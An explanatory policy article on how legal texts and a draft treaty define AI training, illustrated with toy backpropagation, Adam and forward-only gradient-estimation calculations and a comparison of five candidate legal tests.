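# Legal tests for AI training: backward passes, optimizer state, persistence, loss reduction and capability gain

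## What happens in a training step, and what a legal test must do

Artificial neural networks, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of stored numbers. Engineers set these numbers, called weights or parameters, through training rather than by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Using the trained network without changing its weights is called inference.

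Since 2023 governments have written rules that apply to training above a certain size, and researchers have drafted treaties that would cap it. Both need a definition of training that companies, inspectors and courts can all apply. The choice of definition depends on what a computer does in a single training step.

### One step on a model with one weight

Take a model with one weight, w, that computes output = w × x. The weight starts at 2, the input x is 3, and the correct answer, or target, is 9.

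The computer multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 6. This run from input to output is the forward pass. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and here it is half the squared error, ½ × (6 − 9)² = 4.5. If the weight w were 3, the output would be 9 and the loss zero, so training should increase it.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes slightly, and it has both a direction and a size. One way to estimate it is to raise w from 2 to 2.001 and run the forward pass again. The loss falls from 4.5 to about 4.491, a drop of 0.009 for a change of 0.001, so the gradient is about −9. Calculus gives the exact figure without another forward pass. The loss changes with the output at a rate equal to the error, 6 − 9 = −3, and the output changes with the weight at a rate equal to the input, 3. Multiplying the two rates gives −9.

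For one weight, the two routes take about the same amount of computation. For a billion weights, brute force takes a billion extra forward passes, which the backward pass (also known as backpropagation) avoids. Suppose the model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, 1 and then 2, so that an input of 3 stays 3 after the first and becomes 6 after the second. The error is again −3. The computer starts at the output and multiplies −3 by the value that entered the last weight, 3, to get that weight's gradient, −9. It then carries the error back through the same weight (−3 × 2 = −6) and multiplies the result by the original input, 3, to get the earlier weight's gradient, −18. One sweep from back to front gives the gradient of every weight, provided the computer has kept the intermediate values from the forward pass.

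The backward pass needs roughly two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, one for the gradient and one to carry the error back. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) accordingly puts a backward pass at about twice as many floating-point operations (FLOP) as a forward pass. These basic arithmetic steps are also the unit in most training thresholds.

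After the backward pass, w is still 2. A separate operation, the update, changes it. In plain gradient descent, the simplest kind of update, the computer multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−9) = 2.09. The output is now 6.27 and the loss is about 3.73. Each further step on this example closes 9% of the remaining distance to w = 3, so ten steps in all bring the weight to about 2.61 and the loss to about 0.68.

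Training can run several backward passes for each update. Gradient accumulation, one of the workloads that *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers, does this by processing several small batches of examples before making a single update.

### What the optimizer leaves in memory

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Plain gradient descent needs nothing from earlier steps, but many developers use optimizers that do. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts Adam among the most common in deep learning. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to keep two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. At each step Adam shrinks the old average by a decay rate and adds a small share of the new value. With their default decay rates, 0.9 and 0.999, and both averages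 starting at zero, the toy model's first step gives:

- average gradient: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−9) = −0.9
- average squared gradient: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 81 = 0.081

Both figures are far too small because they consist mostly of the starting zeros. Adam corrects for this by dividing each average by the weight that real gradients have in it, which at the first step is 0.1 for the average of gradients and 0.001 for the average of squares. The results are −9 and 81, the true gradient and its square. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) considers a gradient that never changes, for which the corrected averages are right from the first step, while the uncorrected average of squares takes on the order of a thousand steps to settle.

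Adam then divides the corrected average gradient by the square root of the corrected average square and multiplies by the learning rate. At the same rate of 0.01, the weight moves by 0.01 × 9/9, from 2 to 2.01, and the loss falls only to about 4.41. A gradient of −90 would have produced the same move, because the gradient's scale cancels out. The learning rate roughly bounds how far any weight can move in one step, which Kingma and Ba count as an advantage.

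The computer can discard the corrected values after the update. For the next step, it keeps −0.9, 0.081 and a count of the steps so far, which together make up the optimizer state. At w = 2.01 the gradient is −8.91, and the stored average becomes 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.1 × (−8.91) = −1.701, so the earlier gradient still affects the new update. A whole model has twice as many stored averages as weights.

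Anyone with access to the training program can print this state. A user of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training, did so in the forum thread *Adam: how to output 1st and 2nd moments m and v*, after a single step on a model with one weight and one added constant. The printout shows averages of −0.0219 and about 0.000048 for the weight. After one step, the first average is a tenth of the gradient, so the gradient was about −0.219.

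### Where inference stops

Inference ends after the forward pass. The model takes in 3 and returns 6. There is no target, so there is no loss or gradient, and w stays at 2 however many times people use the model. Some operations do more than inference but less than a full training step.

| What the computer does | Weight afterwards | Loss on the example afterwards | What stays in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
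| Forward pass only (inference) | 2 | none, as there is no target | nothing |
| Forward pass and loss (evaluation) | 2 | 4.5 | nothing |
| Forward and backward pass, no update | 2 | 4.5 | the gradient, −9, until the program clears it |
| Plain gradient step | 2.09 | 3.73 | nothing the next step needs |
| First Adam step | 2.01 | 4.41 | −0.9, 0.081 and a step count |

### Why a law needs the line

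Existing thresholds count the computation that goes into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes regulating AI through computation as "a governance of training".

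The line between training models and running them matters even more under a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², while letting people keep using existing models. Inspectors monitoring chips would first establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. If they could not tell, they would have to tolerate hidden training or stop permitted use.

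Scher and colleagues limit training because a model that can cause a catastrophe can do so through inference alone, so the halt has to come before anyone trains it. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference too, and they expect those controls to be more invasive. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add the practical reason that large training runs are expensive. They estimated the computing cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million, so a threshold at that level applies to well-resourced developers but not to small firms and academics.

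The definition of training matters more when somebody alters a finished model, since hardly anyone would dispute that building a large model from scratch is training. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower data, usually took around 1% of the computation of the original run. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. They would still exclude this later work when counting training computation, partly because developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. Scher and colleagues would include it, with a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training of finished models.

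Some researchers doubt that the boundary between training and inference will hold. *Beyond Training* points out that developers can elicit additional capability by letting a model reason for longer, or by drawing many answers and picking among them, sometimes with about as much compute as a small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary may become unreliable as inference and fine-tuning both become more powerful. This is a forecast, and the problem it raises affects every rule limited to training, however training is defined.

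The simplest definition of training, any change to a model's weights, includes harmless operations and can miss gains in ability. An engineer who rounds a model's weights, for example from 2.09 to 2.1, so that the model fits on a cheaper chip has changed the weights without teaching the model anything. A user who puts worked examples in a prompt may get better answers even though the weights stay fixed.

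### Five candidate tests

A drafter could instead build the definition on some other feature of the training step or its result. Five candidates are:

- Under a backward-pass test, an activity is training if it computes gradients by a backward pass, as in the calculation that gives −9.
- Under an optimizer-state test, an activity is training if the computer keeps running averages of past gradients, such as −0.9 and 0.081, for use in later steps.
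- Under a persistence test, a change counts as training only if it outlasts the session that made it, as when someone saves the weight 2.09 for later use.
- Under a loss test, an activity is training if it lowers the model's loss on reference data, a fixed data set that the parties agree in advance.
- Under a capability test, an activity is training if the model's score on an agreed set of tasks rises between two dates.

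A rule could also combine several of these, or use one to decide which activities deserve a closer look.

### How to judge a test

Heim and Koessler largely took the meaning of training for granted and asked which measurement should determine whether a model is regulated. They consider training computation a suitable first filter because it tracks risk and cost, is easy to measure and hard to circumvent, and can be checked by outsiders and estimated before a run starts. Most of these qualities also matter for a definition of training, and three of them are the main criteria here.

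Fidelity is how closely a test picks out the activities that create the risk the rule is meant to reduce. A test can fail by including harmless work or by leaving out dangerous work. Even a good measurement is only an indirect indicator of harm. Heim and Koessler explain that training computation correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that computation is too imperfect a proxy to define when a risky activity may go ahead. How much fidelity a test needs therefore depends on the legal consequence of meeting it, and a definition that triggers a notification can be rougher than one that triggers a prohibition.

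Resistance to gaming is how much a developer must sacrifice to get the forbidden result by a method the test does not cover. The sacrifice may be extra computation, lost time or a worse model. Heim and Koessler consider training computation fairly robust because a developer who cuts it generally ends up with a less capable model. The brute-force calculation finds the same gradient of −9 with no backward pass, but it takes one more multiplication in the toy model and would take a billion more forward passes in a model with a billion weights. How much protection a backward-pass test offers depends on whether anyone can find a less demanding way around it. Motive makes little difference, since a new method that researchers adopt purely to save money escapes the test's wording just as well as one they invent to evade it.

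Observability is whether an inspector with realistic access could establish that an activity meets the test. Access varies a good deal. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents chips and controls only the software running on them from an operator who owns the machines and controls everything on them. Their detection method reads nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, without accessing the model's weights, code or data. An inspector limited to such readings cannot look up the value 0.081 in memory and has to infer what the chip is doing from its physical effects. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* uses one such effect, a dip in electric current around the optimizer update. Fuller access would make inspection easier but would also expose trade secrets. Heim and Koessler value computation as a measure partly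 because a cloud provider can verify it without seeing a model's design or training data.

A legal test also raises the question of ex ante declarability, which is whether a developer can know, and so declare, before starting that an activity will meet the test. Developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the computation from the model's design and the amount of data. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, from the first day of the run. Duties to notify or to seek approval, including the approval that Scher and colleagues propose for runs above 10²² FLOP, depend on this advance knowledge. A penalty imposed afterwards does not depend on it in the same way, although a developer who could not have known that its work would count as training would have a fair complaint.

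## The texts: how laws and draft treaties define training

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for the computation used in training, but its list of definitions has no entry for training. The closest is the entry for training data, which is data used to train a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". This doesn't specify which computation counts, so a developer has to consult one article, one recital and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

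### Article 51 and Recital 111

Article 51 determines which general-purpose models count as models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce that risk. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A model belongs to this class if the Commission designates it or if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results and other evidence.

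The underlying test in Article 51 is therefore one of capability, but it compares a model with its competitors, whereas the capability test described earlier compares a model with its earlier version. An engineer could double a weak model's scores without bringing it near the most advanced models. The earlier test would count that work as training, but the model's class under Article 51 would stay the same.

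According to Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the computation a developer has to add up includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training (the first large run on general data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

The word "intended" makes the developer's purpose important, so under the recital's wording a run can count even if it doesn't improve the model. The recital's examples include synthetic data generation, in which a model generates text that it or another model later trains on. Generating the text takes only forward passes, so a backward-pass test would exclude this computation.

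The European Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as the life of a single model, including the provider's further development after release, and expects providers to track their computation throughout. This is broader than a literal reading of "prior to deployment", which would also exclude whatever a developer does to a model after release.

### Which computation the Commission counts

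The Commission measures training computation in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it uses a wider, cumulative total that generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

The narrower measure is close to the plain definition of training as any change to the weights, but it counts only computation that leads to the change. In the toy model from the previous section, it would count the forward pass, the backward pass and the Adam update, because all three contribute to moving the weight from 2 to 2.01. It would also count the extra forward pass in the brute-force estimate. A developer who switched to forward-only training, which finds useful weight changes using forward passes alone, would therefore not be exempt.

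The wider total includes some work that involves no training step. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data, keeps the best 10 for training and does not publish the data, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best. If an engineer merges two models by averaging their weights, the averaging takes almost no computation, but the Commission adds the computation used to train both models. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, both below the threshold, therefore produces a model above it, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

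The Commission also lists computation that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluating a model or testing it for harmful behavior
- exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it
- training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
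- recomputing intermediate values that the program discarded to save memory.

Developers normally use backward passes to train reward models and parent models for distillation, and in much of their exploratory research. A backward pass is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for computation to count under the guidelines.

The distillation exception distorts the compute count the most. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses the parent's unpublished answers to train a small model with 10²⁴. The small model's total includes its own 10²⁴ and the compute used to generate the answers, but none of the parent's 5 × 10²⁵, although the parent's training may be the source of much of the small model's ability.

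In its annex on estimating computation, the Commission does mention backward passes, observing that essentially all general-purpose models today use them in training, along with forward passes. It approximates the total computation for a typical large language model as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is consistent with the ratio given earlier, with about two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

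The factor of 6 would be wrong for forward-only training, but the guidelines let providers use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30%. One alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. For an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours, at a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% use, the result is about 10²³ operations. This method applies whatever the chips were computing, although someone still has to decide which hours belong to training.

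### When a modification makes a new provider

In the European Commission's view, a company that adapts somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

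For an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models, since the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because computation usually grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. Training on the same extra data takes ten times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter on companies that adapt large models.

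A third of the original training compute is a lot for a modification. If fine-tuning takes around 1% of the original compute, as Heim and Koessler found in 2024, it would use 3 × 10²³ FLOP in this example, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

The legal result also depends on who does the training. If the original provider fine-tunes its model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, that computation counts toward the model's cumulative total, but an unrelated company that does the same fine-tuning normally takes on no provider duties. The chips perform the same forward passes, backward passes and updates in both cases, so an inspector could not tell from the hardware which rule applies.

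The criterion is only indicative, which leaves some room to count modifications that use little compute but have large effects. When deciding what counts as a general-purpose model, the Commission explicitly gives a model's abilities priority over its training compute. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is outside the category. By the same reasoning, a small fine-tuning run that significantly changed a model's capabilities could make a company a provider, but the guidelines contain no example of this.

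### American texts

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It does not define training either. It defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, which assumes the reader already knows what training is.

California's total includes the original training run and any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer later applies. The statute's definitions do not explain when a modification is material. Rounding the weights to fit a cheaper chip would probably not qualify, and merging two models might. The definitions also do not mention synthetic data. The Commission counts the forward passes used to generate it, but a developer could argue that they do not count in California.

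SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. On a plain reading, a company that spends 10²⁴ operations fine-tuning another developer's model is not a frontier developer, however much the model changes.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act, later amended, that explicitly covered distillation. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million. A distilled model was covered because of where its abilities came from, even if its own training was small.

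In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 that defined training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power. The rule gave techniques from pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order.

That definition doesn't mention parameters, which makes it unusually broad. A chatbot that gives better answers after reading worked examples in its prompt is, in one sense, learning from data, which researchers call in-context learning. A court would probably have used the definition's examples to read it more narrowly, but a company checking whether it had to report would have found nothing in the basic wording to separate training from some everyday use.

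### The MIRI draft, word by word

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines a training run in much more detail, as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods".

The verb "optimize" separates training from other changes to the weights. An engineer who rounds a weight from 2.09 to 2.1 changes it without trying to improve it, so ordinary rounding is not a training run. Averaging two models once is probably not one either. But a developer who tries hundreds of mixtures and keeps the one with the best score is optimizing.

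"Optimizes" can mean either trying to improve something or succeeding. If it required success, a failed run would not be training, and inspectors would need to measure loss before and after each run on data that the draft does not specify. The first reading is more natural because engineers call a procedure optimization whether or not it works, and because the draft requires developers to report a large run before it starts, when nobody knows whether it will succeed.

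The definition applies to the AI's parameters, which Scher and colleagues explain as the specifications of how information passes through a neural network, such as weights and biases (constants that the network adds). Prompts, tools and the software around a model are not parameters. The definition does not require the change to last. Test-time training, which updates some of a model's parameters by gradient steps while it is answering, would count even if the program discarded the updates a minute later.

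Prompt tuning is harder to classify. A developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses gradient steps, with backward passes through the whole model, to find a set of numbers to insert in front of the user's prompt. Lawyers could argue either way about whether those numbers are parameters of the AI.

The object also ties the definition to neural networks. The draft's definition of AI is much wider, covering any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Developers of AI that doesn't use neural networks could therefore be subject to the general ban on building superintelligence without conducting a "training run". Scher and colleagues expect the agreement would need updating if such an approach emerged.

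The definition's open list of methods allows it to cover new training techniques. "Gradient-based" covers both the ordinary backward pass and the brute-force estimate of the gradient. "Other search/learning methods" adds procedures that use no gradient, such as trying random changes and keeping those that help, so a developer who trained a model without backward passes would still be training under the definition. Its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by competing against itself) and large searches for good settings, such as the learning rate, if the search updates parameters.

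The list is so open that hardly any method falls outside it, so only the verb and the object limit the definition much. The definition is therefore hard to game, but it also counts trivial work as a training run, such as a student adjusting one weight by trial and error.

Scher and colleagues define "methods used to create frontier models" to include model designs, optimizers, data generation and training algorithms, but not methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Prompting would also fall outside the definition of a training run, because it optimizes no parameters. Limits on training would therefore not apply to a user who improves a model's answers through better prompts, even if the gain is large. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they believe nobody can reliably predict them before training.

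### Thresholds and the whitelist

Nobody needs approval for training below 10²² FLOP, so the thresholds don't affect the student's experiment. The lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which means training after a model's first large run and any training of a model that existed before the agreement.

Scher and colleagues set the general ban at 10²⁴, slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was at about 3 × 10²⁴. The ceiling of 10²³ applies to the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them but might still prevent large modifications.

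Reaching 10²² FLOP, the bottom of the range, takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. The chips cost around $500,000 in total, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach the threshold by accident. The draft also bans larger clusters outside monitored facilities, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 chips would take about two years. A hidden project would face that delay whatever training method it used, so the agreement offers some protection that does not depend on how it defines training.

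The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, while Scher and colleagues take the higher of the raw number of operations and its equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic. Under their method, switching to less precise 8-bit operations would not lower a developer's count, but using 32-bit operations would raise it.

The draft is weaker on repeated runs. The Commission and California both add later work to the original total, but the draft's articles on definitions and training limits have no explicit rule for adding up successive runs. A developer could fine-tune an existing model in 20 runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each below the level that requires approval, and reach 1.8 × 10²³, well above the ceiling for post-training. Inspectors could argue that all 20 runs are one "computational process", but the draft would be clearer if it made this explicit.

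Above 10²², a run may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agreement's technical agency would maintain. The developer has to hand over all its training code, and on-site inspectors representing the United States and China check it against the list and approve the run in writing. Either side can withhold approval. Using a new forward-only method would count as training under the open definition, and the whitelist would bar the method from every run above 10²² until the agency approved it. Inspectors could also take an unfamiliar technique as evidence of prohibited research.

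The whitelist applies only to runs that someone has declared or discovered, so it does not help an inspector who is trying to tell whether a chip is training anything. It also needs a rule for deciding when a variation on an approved technique becomes a new one. The draft would let inspectors approve a set of small changes in advance, but it does not define "small".

Another version of the draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run the same way in *Article II*. *Article IV* sets the same numerical limits but has no whitelist. Officials would still receive the training code for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but the run could go ahead if they neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. So a new training method would be legal under this version unless somebody noticed it and objected.

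### The texts against the five tests

None of these texts defines training by optimizer state or a fall in loss. The MIRI draft mentions optimizers only as one kind of method among several. None of the texts requires a change to outlast the session that made it, and none measures a rise in capability between two dates, although capability plays a part in the EU texts.

| Text | Backward pass | Optimizer state | Persistence | Loss reduction | Capability gain | What decides |
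|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 and Recital 111 | no | no | no | no | partly, through the aim of enhancing capabilities | computation on activities meant to improve the model |
| European Commission, ordinary models | only in a formula for estimates | no | no | no | no | computation that leads directly to parameter updates |
| European Commission, systemic risk | only in a formula for estimates | no | no | no | partly, but unmeasured | all computation that contributes to capabilities, with exceptions |
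| European Commission, changes by another company | only in a formula for estimates | no | no | no | partly, as a "significant change" | a third of the original computation, as a guide |
| California, SB 53 | no | no | no | no | no | computation on training and material modifications |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | no | no | no | no | no | computation and cost, or distillation from a covered model |
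| US Commerce Department, 2024 proposal | no | no | no | no | no | learning from data |
| Scher and colleagues | covered but not required | no | no | no | no | optimizing parameters by any search or learning method |

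## The mathematics: gradients estimated without a backward pass

A drafter who wants the legal test for training to require a backward pass needs to know what a developer loses by not using one. Part of the answer is that the gradient is a property of the loss, and a backward pass is only one way to calculate it.

### Two forward passes and a division

In the toy model, with w = 2, an input of 3 and a target of 9, an engineer can raise w to 2.1 and run the model. The output is 6.3 and the loss is ½ × (6.3 − 9)² = 3.645. With w lowered to 1.9, the output is 5.7 and the loss is 5.445. Dividing the difference in loss, 3.645 − 5.445 = −1.8, by the difference in w, 0.2, gives −9, the exact gradient. A learning rate of 0.01 then moves w to 2.09, which produces the same trained model as a backward pass would.

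A single nudge upward would have given (3.645 − 4.5) / 0.1 = −8.55. This one-sided estimate is distorted because the loss curve bends, which adds 0.045 to the loss on either side of w = 2. Subtracting one side from the other cancels the added amount, and the cancellation is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For a more complicated loss, a small error remains, which shrinks with the square of the nudge.

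Nudging weights one at a time is too slow for a large model, so faster methods nudge all the weights at once in a random direction and estimate every weight's gradient from the change in loss.

### Random nudges

One such method is simultaneous perturbation, which Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, recommends for problems with many variables. The computer draws a random sign, Δᵢ = +1 or −1, for each weight. It measures the loss L with every weight moved by a small amount c in the direction of its sign, then with every weight moved the opposite way. The same two losses serve for all the weights:

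estimate for weight i = [L(w + cΔ) − L(w − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

In the two-weight model, the weights are 1 and 2, and the backward pass gave gradients of −18 and −9. With c = 0.1 and both signs positive, the weights become 1.1 and 2.1 and the loss is about 2.142. Moving both weights down, to 0.9 and 1.9, gives a loss of about 7.488. Subtracting the second loss from the first and dividing by 0.2 gives −26.73, the estimate for both weights.

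| Direction of the nudge | Estimate for the weight 1 | Estimate for the weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights the same way | −26.73 | −26.73 |
| Weights in opposite ways | −9.09 | +9.09 |
| Average of the two | −17.91 | −8.82 |
| Backward pass | −18 | −9 |

Each estimate is poor, and one has the wrong sign. The average is nearly right because each weight's estimate contains its own gradient plus the other weight's gradient multiplied by a random sign. The other weight's gradient is added as often as it is subtracted, so it averages to zero. The remaining error comes from the size of the nudge. With c = 0.01 the averages are −17.9991 and −8.9982, which fits Spall's result that the bias is proportional to c².

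Evolution strategies use random numbers from a bell curve instead of signs. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used them to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The computer makes many randomly altered copies of the model, scores each one, and moves the weights toward the copies that did well. With m pairs of copies, each pair altered in opposite directions, the estimate is:

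estimate for weight i = 1/(2mσ) × Σₖ [L(w + σεₖ) − L(w − σεₖ)] × εₖᵢ

Here εₖ is the list of random numbers for pair k, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the nudge. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) gives this form for a score to be maximized, with an error of order σ².

The original formula of Salimans and colleagues uses one loss per copy, L(w + σε) × ε/σ. Its average is also correct, but a single draw can be far off. In the one-weight model, with σ = 0.1, it contains the term 4.5 × ε/0.1 = 45ε, which carries no information about the gradient and usually outweighs the −9. In practice, Salimans and colleagues removed this term by pairing the copies.

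Strictly, evolution strategies estimate the gradient of a blurred loss, which is the average loss over nearby weights. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) shows that paired and unpaired estimates both equal this gradient on average. It also shows that, for a convex (bowl-shaped) loss whose slope never exceeds M, blurring raises the loss by at most σM√n, where n is the number of weights. With a billion weights, M = 1 and σ = 10⁻⁶, this limit is about 0.03.

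### Exact slopes without going backward

A program can also use forward-mode differentiation to calculate the exact slope of the loss along a random direction. This method uses the same calculus as a backward pass but works from front to back. Alongside each value, the program computes the rate at which that value changes as the weights move in the chosen direction.

One direction raises both weights of the toy model equally. Along it, the value after the first weight is 3 and changes at a rate of 3. The value after the second weight is 6 and changes at a rate of 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9, because both the incoming value and the weight are changing. The error is −3, so the loss changes at a rate of −3 × 9 = −27. The two-loss method gave −26.73 for the same direction.

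Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, turn this slope into an estimate for every weight by multiplying it by the direction v:

estimate = (slope of the loss along v) × v

They prove that the estimate is right on average. If gᵢ is the true gradient of weight i, its estimate is gᵢvᵢ² plus a term gⱼvᵢvⱼ for every other weight j. They draw the entries of v independently, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so vᵢ² averages 1 and vᵢvⱼ averages 0, which leaves gᵢ. The argument also covers evolution strategies when the nudges are tiny.

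*Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) notes that every nonzero individual estimate lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient, so a small enough step against the estimate lowers the loss.

Forward mode complicates the drafting because the program computes a derivative without running backward. The label "gradient-free" doesn't help much, since it can cover methods that compute derivatives. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny apply it to a family of estimators that includes one using exact slopes along random directions. According to *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), that is why they don't call the family "derivative-free". The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids the problem through its open wording.

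### The price of doing without

A backward pass returns a gradient for every weight, but the computation it needs relative to a forward pass does not grow with the number of weights. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, explains that a forward pass is a long chain of simple operations, and the backward pass does a small fixed amount of work for each one. Salimans and colleagues estimate that dropping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per run, which matches the two-to-one ratio given earlier.

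The saving per step comes with a lot of noise. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) calculate that, with d weights and n random directions per step, the estimate's squared length averages (d + n − 1)/n times that of the true gradient. In the two-weight model, with tiny nudges, the estimates are (−27, −27) and (−9, +9). Their squared lengths, 1,458 and 162, average 810. The true gradient's squared length is 18² + 9² = 405, so the ratio is 2, the number of weights.

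When a model has a billion weights and its gradient is estimated from one direction, nearly all of the estimate is noise. To keep the noise from raising the loss, the developer has to cut the learning rate by a factor of about a billion, and without further assumptions each step then achieves about a billionth as much as a step using the exact gradient. Averaging 1,000 directions per step reduces the factor to about a million but takes 1,000 times as many forward passes, so the total work stays about the same.

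Nesterov and Spokoiny proved bounds that support the same conclusion. For a convex loss that may have kinks, a method with full gradients needs on the order of M²R²/ε² steps, where R is the starting distance from the best weights and ε is the excess loss the developer will accept. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, the Nesterov–Spokoiny bound grows in proportion to n when the method uses exact slopes along random directions, and to n² when it uses differences between losses. Later researchers reduced the n² to n, which is the best possible in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor.

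If a job needs 10,000 steps with full gradients, a forward-only method on a billion weights could need about 10¹³ steps, ignoring constants. Neural network losses are not convex, so this is only a rough guide to the difficulty.

Spall trained a network of 412 weights to control a simulated wastewater plant. Over 80 steps, simultaneous perturbation reached about the same accuracy as changing one weight at a time, with 160 loss measurements instead of 65,920. Neither method had exact gradients. Spall reports that, in the long run, the distance from the best weights shrinks with the number of steps k as k^(−1/2) for methods with direct gradient measurements and generally as k^(−1/3) for those without. At these rates, cutting the distance tenfold takes about 100 times as many steps with direct gradient measurements and 1,000 times as many without. He warns that such long-run rates may not describe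 runs of practical length.

Most of the noise comes from choosing a direction at random, so computing the slope exactly does not remove it. Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025), in *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, observe that this noise has made it hard to scale forward-mode methods beyond small networks, and that attempts to reduce it have introduced considerable bias.

Developers still have a legitimate reason to use forward-only training, because storing the intermediate values for a backward pass takes a lot of memory. Malladi and colleagues' method, MeZO, needs only as much memory as inference. It regenerates its random direction from a short seed when needed, never stores a gradient for the whole model, and has to record only one number per step. A rule that tested for a stored gradient would therefore miss it as well.

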